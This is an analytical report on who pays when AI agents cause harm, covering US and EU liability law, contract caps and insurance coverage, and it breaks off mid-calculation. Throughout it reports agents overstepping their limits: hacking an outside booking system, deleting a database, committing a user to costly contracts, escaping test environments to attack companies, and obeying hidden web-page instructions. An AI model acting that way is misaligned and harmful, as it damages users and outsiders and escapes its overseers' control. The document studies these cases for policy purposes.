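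*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Paul Ohm of Georgetown University was more optimistic, telling a Senate hearing in September 2026 that judges could adapt centuries-old principles to AI, but he still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, Roll Call, 2026). Negligence doesn't require intent, so it avoids the problem with hacking law. Weil's warning still applies if everyone took reasonable care, or if the victim lost only money.

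### Dividing responsibility

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. In the gym's case, the vendor couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had decided on its own to hack the booking system, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack or that the user had turned off a safeguard. AB 316 doesn't make anyone strictly liable or set rules for dividing the loss.

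Colorado's legislature passed a law in 2026 that divides fault between developers and deployers, but only for automated tools that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire someone or approve a loan. It could matter in a dispute like *Mobley*, but it wouldn't help the gym or the company with the deleted database.

In other cases, state rules on shared fault apply. Suppose a jury finds the vendor 60% at fault for the gym's $50,000 loss and the user 40% at fault, and the vendor is bankrupt. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the gym can collect $20,000 from the user. In a state that makes defendants jointly liable, it can collect the full $50,000 from him, if he has the money. Joint liability protects victims better, but here it would make the user pay the vendor's share even though he had less control over the agent's behaviour.

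Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes dividing responsibility according to how the user and the system interacted. Courts would examine the log of the agent's work and ask four questions about the step that caused the harm:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
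4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one or one affecting an outsider, without asking for confirmation?

Which older doctrine applies depends on how much control the user had. If the user controlled every step, ordinary product law covers defects in the tool. If the user set the goal and the agent chose the means, Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. Such a client generally isn't liable for the contractor's careless methods. Since the software can't pay, Yao would hold liable the developer or deployer that let it act without limits.

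Yao's third category, "autonomous drift", covers an agent that pursues a goal the user never gave it. An employer generally isn't liable for harm caused by an employee who abandons the job to run a personal errand, which lawyers call a frolic. By analogy, the user would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. A separate rule covers professionals who follow an AI system's advice, such as lawyers who file a brief with invented cases. They would be responsible for checking the advice unless the product had hidden how uncertain it was.

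In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to find him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He couldn't pay that, but ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The sponsorship was a means to the goal he had set, so Yao treats this as the contractor case. The developer, tool provider or deployer might be liable if the agent had no spending limit or confirmation step. The user might share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent full authority to make contracts.

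The proposal rewards safeguards that a court can check. A developer would meet Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard by building in confirmation before high-risk actions, clear signs of uncertainty, regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and secure logs. These features are much easier to prove than years of research on safer models, so developers might put too much effort into visible features and too little into training. Yao accepts that users may get used to confirmation prompts and that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions. The framework is also better at separating the user's share of liability from everyone else's than at dividing the rest. In the Davos case, three kinds of company might be liable, and the contractor analogy doesn't establish which of them should pay.

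The company facing the claim will often control the logs. Yao would let courts hold missing or incomplete records against it, which would give vendors a reason to keep good ones. The problem is worse when agents from several companies work together. Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes an agent that hands a task to another company's agent, which then calls a third. No human chose this combination, and the user may not know which companies took part. AB 316 stops companies from blaming the software's autonomy, but not from blaming one another. Srinivasan proposes compulsory logs at every handover and a verifiable identity for each agent. One option for dividing the loss is to presume that the company behind the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. Outsiders could then start with one defendant instead of reconstructing the whole chain.

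### The federal dispute

Congress could replace much of this uncertainty with a national rule, but politicians disagree about what the rule should be. In March 2026 the White House published a national policy framework that called for one federal standard in place of differing state laws on AI development. Tran reports that the framework recommended barring states from making developers pay when other people use their models to break the law. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) reports that the White House also warned against vague standards and open-ended liability.

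The administration's tone changed after several companies disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems. In a September interview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a "liability shield" for AI companies and said OpenAI's managers were responsible for an intrusion by its agents at Hugging Face, an AI platform (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes this as part of a wider policy of relying on existing liability law instead of new rules.

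The March framework and the October policy conflict less than they appear to. If a criminal tells an agent to rob a bank's customers, the framework would protect the developer. If a user asks for a fitness class and the agent decides to hack the gym, there may be no unlawful use by a third party to blame. Many cases will fall between these two. Tran expects disputes over whether a harm came from a product's design or from how someone used it. Tran also thinks that states might avoid imposing broad safety duties if federal law protected developers from claims over users' conduct.

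Members of Congress have proposed several ways of making developers pay more often:

| Proposal | Main rule | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Product liability for developers, including strict liability for unreasonably dangerous systems | Referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025 |
| Senate discussion draft | Negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers | Circulated in March 2026, not yet introduced then |
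| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Liability for developers that fail to put reasonable limits on models' hacking abilities, and for users who deploy agents recklessly | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care | Draft released in October 2026 |

None of these proposals has become law. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg) describes the discussion draft. The Hawley-Murphy bill includes both criminal and civil liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

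The AI LEAD Act would do the most to change the contracts described earlier. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, it would void developers' terms that unreasonably limit liability. A company using an agent for its own business would count as a deployer, and would be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. It might also have to pay in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. That risk would give businesses a reason to choose developers that can pay for their mistakes.

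Supporters of developer liability argue that developers have the most control. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stronger AI rules, points out that developers choose the training data, tests and safety mechanisms, then use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can't fix the model. The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act add that liability leaves developers free to decide how to make their products safe (Senate Judiciary Committee). This is an advantage over detailed regulation when the government doesn't know which safeguards work best.

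Opponents worry that liability would hurt American companies. At the September hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. Companies also generally aren't liable when someone misuses a product they sold legally, and a developer can't supervise every customer. These arguments are stronger against the CLAIM Act than against the Hawley-Murphy bill, because the CLAIM Act could make a developer pay even if it had put reasonable limits on its model's hacking abilities. By Tsoy's reasoning, charging developers for accidents they can't prevent could leave them with less money for safety. But strict liability would also give them a reason to invest in research that a court could never judge.

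Bessent's claim that existing liability is the best guarantee of safety is most plausible for physical injuries, because courts readily hear lawsuits over them and outsiders haven't agreed to a cap on damages. The claim is much less convincing for deleted data and lost income. A new statute would change that only if it defined harm to include purely financial loss.

Federal policy may be shifting again. In November the Super Intelligence Force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report serious incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post by Emergent, which sells AI tools for building apps. The advice would affect regulators' penalties but wouldn't stop private lawsuits. If the reports became public, they could help later victims show that a developer already knew about a hazard.

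## Liability law in the European Union and other jurisdictions

From December 2026, consumers should have a stronger claim in the European Union than in the United States when an AI agent destroys their files. A new EU law makes software companies liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it overrides the liability caps in their contracts. The law does almost nothing for businesses that lose data, whose claims still depend on their contracts and on national rules.

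### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put it into effect. The directive originally covered products placed on the market after that date, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports a correction that adds products placed on the market on the date itself. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, though a product can count as new if an update makes it riskier in ways its maker hadn't planned for.

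Many countries are late in putting the directive into national law. In August, Reed Smith counted only three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*). A consumer generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so people in the late countries may have to wait for their national laws before they can use the new rules.

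The directive counts software as a product even if it runs in the cloud, while US courts are still working out whether software is a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If an agent meets this standard and still deletes a file, its maker owes nothing, so the rule is less strict than the strict liability in Shavell's model.

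Courts must consider foreseeable uses of a product, including mistakes people make when they aren't concentrating. A vendor whose agent asks for approval fifty times a day may therefore have trouble blaming a user who approved a request without reading it. Warnings alone don't make a dangerous product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But the release of a better product, such as a more careful model, doesn't by itself make the older one defective.

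#### Who the victim can sue

The agent vendor is liable as the manufacturer, and so is any company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand. The model developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A distributor becomes liable if nobody higher up the chain can be identified within the EU and the distributor fails to name its supplier within a month of being asked.

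A victim can claim the full amount from any liable company, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. This helps with the judgment-proof problem, because a large developer may have to pay when a start-up that built on its model goes bankrupt. The developer therefore has a reason to care which companies it supplies. It can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the start-up's product design, for example because the start-up removed a confirmation step.

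Cloud providers are less exposed to liability. An online service counts as part of the agent only if the agent's manufacturer supplies it or agrees to its integration, and merely making a connection possible isn't enough. The victim could argue that the provider's own software was defective because it deleted everything at once, but the provider would answer that it executed the command exactly as given. The directive therefore gives providers only a weak incentive to add the deletion delay that would have helped PocketOS.

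#### Proving the claim

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that a non-specialist can understand. The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these conditions holds:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
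- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, without explaining how the AI system works. The company can rebut all of these presumptions, and good logs and test records make that much easier.

The company can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. What the company knew doesn't matter, so a published paper on agents that erase databases would undermine this defence. Like the gross negligence exception in some vendors' contracts, the defence does more to encourage fixing known hazards than looking for new ones. Countries can exclude it, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to do so.

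If a criminal hides instructions on a web page and a defective agent obeys them, the criminal's part in the damage doesn't reduce what the company owes the victim. A court can reduce the payment if the victim was careless, much like the defence of contributory negligence in the accident model. The company cannot use contract terms to limit its liability to the victim.

### A consumer's photos and a company's database

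Suppose a woman asks an agent to remove duplicates from a folder, and it deletes ten years of family photos. She can argue that this was an obvious malfunction, and the vendor can't rely on a $100 liability cap. If she pays a specialist €800 to recover the photos, she can claim that amount. If she can restore them from a backup for free, she has probably lost nothing that the directive covers.

If the photos cannot be recovered, her claim may be worth very little. Family photos have almost no market value, and she can claim for distress only if national law allows it. Few people would go to court alone over such a small sum, but EU law lets consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people. If one faulty update cost 10,000 customers €800 each, the vendor could face a claim for €8 million.

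The company that lost its customer database has no claim, because only natural persons (human beings) can claim. A self-employed person's claim for the same loss would also fail, because the directive excludes data used for work, even if its owner also uses it privately. It excludes physical property only if the owner uses it exclusively for work.

| What the agent does | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
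| Deletes a consumer's family photos | Yes | Private data |
| Ruins a freelancer's laptop, used for work and at home | Yes, except for the work files | Mixed use is allowed for property but not for data |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No | Not a natural person; data used for work |
| Sends a consumer's money to the wrong account | No | Purely financial loss |
| Takes a stranger's place in a fitness class | No | No injury, damaged property or lost data |

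ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the third-party seller's new liability with the position of bank customers who give an agent their login details. JPMorgan Chase warned in October that these customers will bear any resulting losses, and the directive wouldn't make the agent's seller repay them.

Vendors of coding agents sell mostly to people who use them for work, so they face little liability under the directive. Businesses may still benefit indirectly. A vendor that adds an undo button because of consumer claims will probably give it to all its customers, since maintaining two versions costs more than one.

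### What remains for businesses

The directive doesn't affect other claims under national law, so the company with the deleted database can still sue for breach of contract. EU law protects consumers against unfair standard terms but has no general equivalent for businesses. Some countries do, including Germany, where courts usually reject a liability cap that covers gross negligence. They strike out the whole invalid clause instead of narrowing it, which can leave the vendor with no cap. This gives vendors a reason to write moderate caps, at least in contracts governed by German law.

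French courts refuse to enforce a liability cap that makes a promise meaningless. In the *Chronopost* case (1996), a courier promised next-day delivery of a company's bid for a contract and delivered it late. The courier's terms limited compensation to the price of the delivery, but France's highest civil court disregarded the limit. By analogy, a vendor that promises its agent will never delete files without permission may be unable to cap its liability at a month's fee when the agent does so. The rule may also discourage clear promises about safety, because a vendor that makes no promises would avoid this problem.

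People who have no contract with the defendant need a claim that doesn't depend on one, and countries also differ on when they allow such claims. If the gym whose booking system crashed were in France, it could in principle recover lost income from anyone whose fault caused the loss. In Germany, it would usually have to show damage to property or a similar protected interest, unless the defendant broke a statute meant to protect people in the gym's position. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act is such a statute.

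#### The AI Act as evidence of carelessness

The AI Act regulates AI systems but doesn't give victims a right to compensation. It can still help them, because national courts can use its duties as benchmarks when deciding whether a company was at fault, as Cristina Frattone explains in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent is built on another company's model, the Act sets separate duties for the model's provider, the agent's provider and the deployer. An agent that screens job applicants is "high-risk", so its provider must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible, while the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the agent. If a deployer let the agent reject applicants without human oversight, a rejected applicant could use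 that breach as evidence of carelessness.

These duties help much less with the accidents that coding agents cause. Nannini and colleagues list coding and customer-service agents mainly under the Act's transparency rules, but disclosing that a product is an AI system doesn't make it less likely to erase a database. The high-risk duties won't apply until December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another (Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

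The Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. One deleted database is too small to be a systemic risk, but a model's tendency to hack outside systems might be one. The gym would therefore have a better chance of using the Act against the developer than against the agent vendor.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims easier. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and formally withdrew it that October.

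Unlike the product directive, this proposal would have covered businesses. If the gym had proved that a vendor carelessly released an agent without testing whether it hacked other systems, a court could have presumed that this carelessness caused the crash unless the vendor showed otherwise. For systems that weren't high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the cause was excessively difficult to prove, and the disclosure power wouldn't have applied. National law would still have decided whether the gym could recover lost income. The company with the deleted database would have gained even less, because the proposal left contractual caps in place.

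Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature, and Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, argues that it is unnecessary because the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026) describes a similar view from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief. National governments were also reluctant. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament in October 2026 that the Commission had supported the proposal but saw no prospect of an agreement (Soares 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

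Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, replies that fines under the Act punish a company without compensating its victims. Fines could still deter carelessness, but only if regulators notice it, whereas victims have their own reason to investigate. Kai Zenner, an aide to the member who led Parliament's work on the proposal, argues in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* that customers will trust European AI more and buy more of it if they know they can get redress.

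Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compares harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The comparison better suits the product directive, which already covers fires and injuries from defective software. Van Sparrentak also wants liability for testing and development, where the product directive does leave a gap. A manufacturer can avoid liability under the directive by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which may be true of an unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory test. Frattone concludes that the proposal's withdrawal hurts victims more than companies, but also criticises the proposal for leaving basic questions open, such as what counts as fault when an AI system causes an accident.

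### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that uses its own standard terms can limit its liability to another business only if the limit is reasonable. Courts consider the two sides' bargaining power and, if the contract caps the amount, whether the supplier could have covered the loss itself or insured against it. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software overstated a district's population, so the council set a local tax too low. The council lost about £1.3 million, but the contract capped the supplier's liability at £100,000. The courts found the cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance cover.

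This test applies to the deleted database, which EU product law does not cover. It also gives suppliers a reason to offer higher caps for higher fees, because a customer who turned down a higher cap has a weaker complaint. But the outcome is hard to predict. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap equal to the price of the software because two experienced businesses had negotiated the deal. The test would usually not apply to a contract governed by Californian law.

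Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 covers damage such as deleted photos. A trader whose digital content damages a consumer's device or files must repair the damage or pay for it if reasonable care would have prevented it.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held a deployer liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after buying his ticket, and the airline refused to refund the difference. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

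Moffatt recovered a purely financial loss because he was a customer who had reasonably relied on the airline's information. A stranger harmed by the same chatbot would have had a harder case. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind other courts, but it encourages deployers to check their agents' answers against their own policies. The decision put no pressure on the company that built the chatbot, because Moffatt sued only the airline. Air Canada could try to recover the money from its supplier, but a claim for C$650 would hardly be worth the legal fees.

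Singapore's IMDA framework for agentic AI is the most specific about safeguards. Besides the human approvals and supplier agreements mentioned earlier, it recommends limiting agents' access in advance, testing them and monitoring them. The framework is voluntary and doesn't determine who pays after an accident, but a Singapore court could treat it as evidence of what a careful company does, as European courts might treat the AI Act. Singapore's courts also apply the same basic test for a duty of care to financial loss as to physical damage, so an outsider like the gym would not automatically lose its case. Most of the framework's advice is for organisations that deploy agents, so a model developer could ignore much of it and leave its customers responsible for the result.

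## What insurance policies cover and exclude

A company whose agent deletes its database can seldom recover much from its suppliers, so its own insurance is often its best hope of getting money back. Businesses buy separate insurance policies for different kinds of events. Many of these policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI losses, which is known as silent coverage, so the company may not find out whether its insurer will pay until it makes a claim.

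### One deleted database, four policies

The $200,000 loss in the earlier example consists of $40,000 to rebuild the data, $130,000 in lost sales and $30,000 in compensation to the company's own customers. No criminal was involved, and the agent used credentials the company had given it.

General liability insurance covers claims against the company by customers or outsiders for bodily injury, property damage and a few other wrongs, such as defamation. It doesn't cover the company's own $170,000 in losses, and it probably doesn't cover the customers' $30,000 either. Since 2001 the standard American policy form has defined tangible property to exclude electronic data, and since 2004 it has also excluded damages for lost or corrupted data. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), customers complained that AOL's software had damaged data and programs on their computers. A federal appeals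 court held that AOL's general liability insurer didn't have to defend AOL, because data and software aren't tangible. Companies can buy an amendment that restores some coverage for data, but the common version applies only if physical damage to something else caused the loss.

Property insurance covers a company's own buildings and equipment against physical loss. In *Ward General v. Employers Fire* (2003), a mistake during a database update wiped out an insurance agency's client records. A California appeals court held that the agency had suffered no physical loss, since its computers still worked. The standard American property form now covers data loss, but mainly from listed causes such as fire and computer viruses, and only up to $2,500 a year unless the company buys more. It excludes damage by employees and by contractors who work on the computer system, and an insurer could argue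 that this exclusion extends to coding agents.

Technology errors-and-omissions (tech E&O) insurance covers claims that a technology company's negligence caused its product or service to fail. If the company sells software, as PocketOS does, this policy applies to its customers' $30,000. A shoe shop with a customer database usually wouldn't have one. The insurer pays only what the company legally owes, so it may not cover refunds the company gives to keep customers happy.

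Cyber insurance fits best because it can cover all three parts of the loss. However, most cyber policies require a security event such as unauthorised access, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). In *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, Salangsang (2026) gives the example of PocketOS, where there was no intruder and the credentials were valid, so there may be nothing to trigger a cyber policy.

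The company could instead claim for "system failure", which many cyber policies cover and define as an unplanned outage without an attack. Some of these policies include outages caused by staff mistakes. The insurer might reply that nothing failed, since the cloud provider's servers carried out a valid command and kept running. Policies also differ on whether system failure cover pays for restoring data or only for lost income. Cover for lost income usually starts after a waiting period. If the $130,000 in lost sales built up evenly over 30 hours, the company would bear $52,000 of it under a 12-hour wait.

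| Policy | Usual trigger | Rebuilding data ($40,000) | Lost sales ($130,000) | Customers' claims ($30,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Claim for injury or damage to tangible property | No | No | Unlikely |
| Property | Physical loss from a covered cause | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
| Tech E&O | Claim that a product or service failed | No | No | Likely, if the company sells technology |
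| Cyber | Security breach, sometimes system failure | Depends on wording | Depends on wording | Depends on wording |

A software company with all four policies might therefore collect only the $30,000, minus its retention (the part of each loss that a policyholder pays itself). With a $25,000 retention, it would collect $5,000.

*The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the law firm Fenwick, calls this "gap risk" and adds that cover often depends on how the claimant describes the event. The same agent could produce a software-defect claim under a tech E&O policy or a discrimination claim under an employment policy. The insurer Chubb likewise tells brokers to expect AI losses to appear as ordinary breach, fraud and negligence claims with more complicated triggers.

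### Exclusions in general liability policies

Verisk, whose ISO business drafts standard wording for American insurers, released three endorsements (policy amendments) in January 2026. Each insurer decides whether to use them.

| Endorsement | Policy it amends | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
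| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some copyright claims. The products policy covers harm from goods a company has sold or work it has finished.

The endorsements define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code (quoted in full in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). This definition is broad enough to include a coding or customer-service agent. But general liability insurance paid little or nothing for deleted data before 2026, so the endorsements take away almost no coverage from the company with the lost database.

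The exclusions matter much more when an agent causes physical harm. Suppose a landlord's AI agent turns off the heating in an empty flat during a frost, and a burst pipe floods the shop below. Ordinary general liability insurance would probably pay the shopkeeper's claim, but an insurer that had added the CG 40 47 exclusion could refuse. The landlord would still owe the money, but the shopkeeper would bear the loss if the landlord couldn't pay. American courts are most willing to help outsiders who suffer this kind of damage, so these exclusions could weaken liability law where it protects outsiders best.

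Nobody knows yet how many policies contain the endorsements. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026) cites an insurance lawyer who said more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the endorsements, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and competition may discourage it from doing so. One widely repeated forecast that 95% of insurers would immediately adopt the exclusions came from a co-founder of Testudo, which sells insurance to companies that have lost their cover.

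### Broader exclusions

W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, introduced what it calls an absolute exclusion for AI in three types of policy: errors and omissions, fiduciary liability, and directors and officers (D&O), which covers claims against a company's managers personally. The exclusion removes cover for any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI "by any person or entity". According to Insurance Journal, it also extends to a policyholder's failure to notice AI-generated content from someone else and to the policyholder's internal rules on AI.

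Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (2026) quotes another insurer's exclusion, which applies to claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. Suppose an accountant makes an arithmetic mistake in a report and then has a chatbot check the spelling. If a client sues over the arithmetic, the claim still involves generative AI in some way. The Berkley wording could apply even if only the client had used the chatbot.

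American courts usually read ambiguous exclusions in the policyholder's favour, but they haven't settled how far these AI exclusions reach, as PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* notes. Policyholders can ask for narrower wording at renewal, although small businesses have less influence over their insurers than large businesses do. S&P Global, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that AIG and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims.

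A broad AI exclusion applies no matter how careful a company is. An accountant who checks every figure an agent produces loses the same cover as one who checks nothing. The exclusion discourages both from using AI at all. That makes sense for reckless uses, but it also deters uses that would have reduced errors.

### Changes to cyber insurance

Most cyber insurers were clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal. They were reviewing their policies in August 2026 after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and attacked outside companies. QBE said its cyber policies would still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said it was developing new cover as new risks appeared, and an executive at MSIG said insurers would have to keep reviewing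 their wording as AI became able to carry out attacks by itself.

QBE's assurance helps a company if a criminal uses AI to break into its systems. It helps less if the company's own agent deletes a database, because there may be no conventional cyber incident. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance company Armilla, said the harder cases are losses with no attacker and possibly no misuse of credentials. In an example from Claims Journal, a company authorises an agent to enter its network and fix security flaws, but the agent exploits one of the flaws and exposes private data.

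Some insurers were also discussing two narrower exclusions. One would apply when a single model or platform causes losses at many organisations. The other would apply when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event. This second exclusion could lead to disputes. If an agent deleted a database to clear an error message, the policyholder could plausibly argue that it malfunctioned, and the insurer that it worked as designed.

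Even a policy that expressly covers AI may set a low sublimit for AI claims, which is a smaller limit within the policy's overall limit. Salangsang warns that a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 available for an AI claim. That would be enough for the deleted database but not for an agent that damaged hundreds of customers' systems.

### Insurance written for AI

In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) finds three approaches in the market: stretching existing policies, adding AI endorsements to them, and selling separate AI policies. Affirmative coverage, which expressly includes AI losses, can be an endorsement or a separate policy. The products differ in whose losses they cover and how much the insurer checks beforehand.

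| Seller | Cover | Checks and limits on who can buy |
|---|---|---|
| Testudo | Claims by others over AI outputs, including financial loss, injury, property damage and disclosure of private data | No invasive audits; excludes AI developers, vendors and companies that customise models |
| Armilla | AI-specific risks such as underperformance and false outputs | Assesses the model first |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Losses when AI performs worse than promised | Assesses the model's performance first |
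| AIUC | AI agents | Certifies agents as well as insuring them |
| AXA XL | Generative AI endorsement to a cyber policy | Sold with cyber cover |
| CFC | Express AI wording in tech E&O, professional and cyber policies | Sold with those policies |

Testudo's policy would help a deployer whose chatbot gave a customer costly advice. The Big “I”, an association of American insurance agents, lists only third-party cover in its description of the policy, so a user that lost its own database would get nothing towards rebuilding it. Testudo might pay the $30,000 in claims by the user's customers if a deletion counts as an AI output. Testudo does not insure vendors, so companies that build agents usually have to rely on tech E&O insurance instead.

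When Armilla launched its performance insurance through Lloyd's, the London insurance market, in 2025, Ramakrishnan said the policy would pay if a model became worse than it had been when Armilla assessed it. A chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% might qualify. If accuracy stayed at 95%, the company would bear the cost of the remaining errors, which it knew about when it bought the policy. This approach works well for frequent errors that a test can measure. It may not pay when a coding agent deletes one database in 10,000 tasks, because the agent may be performing as well as it did in the test.

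The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies agents against its own standard, which requires repeated technical testing. Such tests can check safeguards that vendors control, including confirmation steps and resistance to hidden instructions on web pages. But a company that sells both the certificate and the insurance has mixed incentives. It earns money by certifying more agents and loses money if those agents cause many insured losses. If another insurer carries most of the risk, the company has less financial reason to avoid certifying unsafe agents.

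Insurers publish few of their limits and full policy wordings, so buyers have trouble comparing these products. Fenwick warns that a new AI endorsement can narrow a policy if it replaces broad coverage that doesn't mention AI with a short list of covered events. A company with a cyber policy that covers any system failure might do better to keep it than to accept an endorsement for AI-related security failures.

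### What an insurer charges

To set a premium, an insurer starts with the expected loss and adds its expenses, a margin for uncertainty and the cost of keeping enough capital for a bad year. In the earlier example, the user with neither safeguard has a 5% chance of a deletion each year, so the expected loss is $10,000 a year.

Insurers normally estimate such probabilities from past claims, but they have few claims involving agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims records for agents will also quickly become outdated. It suggests using an agent's results in realistic tests in place of claims history, then adjusting the price for the agent's safeguards and the industry in which it works. Trout, the lead author, works for AIUC, which sells this kind of testing, though the many co-authors include people from other insurers, universities,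 OpenAI and Anthropic.

Zhu would also base the price on what the agent has authority to do. A model carries modest risk when it drafts text for a person to review, and much more when it is connected to a payment system. Underwriters would therefore ask which systems the agent can change and which actions need approval. This fits Darapaneni and colleagues' formula, in which expected harm rises with action authority even if the model's reliability stays the same.

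Tests provide less information about rare disasters. If an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without deleting anything important, its true rate of such deletions could still plausibly be as high as three in 1,000 tasks. A company that runs 1,000 tasks a year might therefore have no such deletions or several. An insurer that can't narrow this range has to charge for the uncertainty or refuse cover.

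#### Many losses at once

Correlated losses are a bigger problem, because insurance works best when one customer's loss doesn't make other customers' losses more likely. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could affect thousands of policyholders at once. Chubb makes the same point about shared vendors in its guide for risk managers.

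Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 users, each with a 5% yearly chance of a $200,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and in 99 years out of 100 it will pay no more than about $13.4 million. Now suppose there is a 1% yearly chance of a faulty model update that wipes every user's database, while other accidents become slightly rarer so that each user's total risk stays at 5%. The insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year, but it might have to pay $200 million at once.

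Assume that every dollar of capital kept ready beyond the expected loss costs the insurer eight cents a year:

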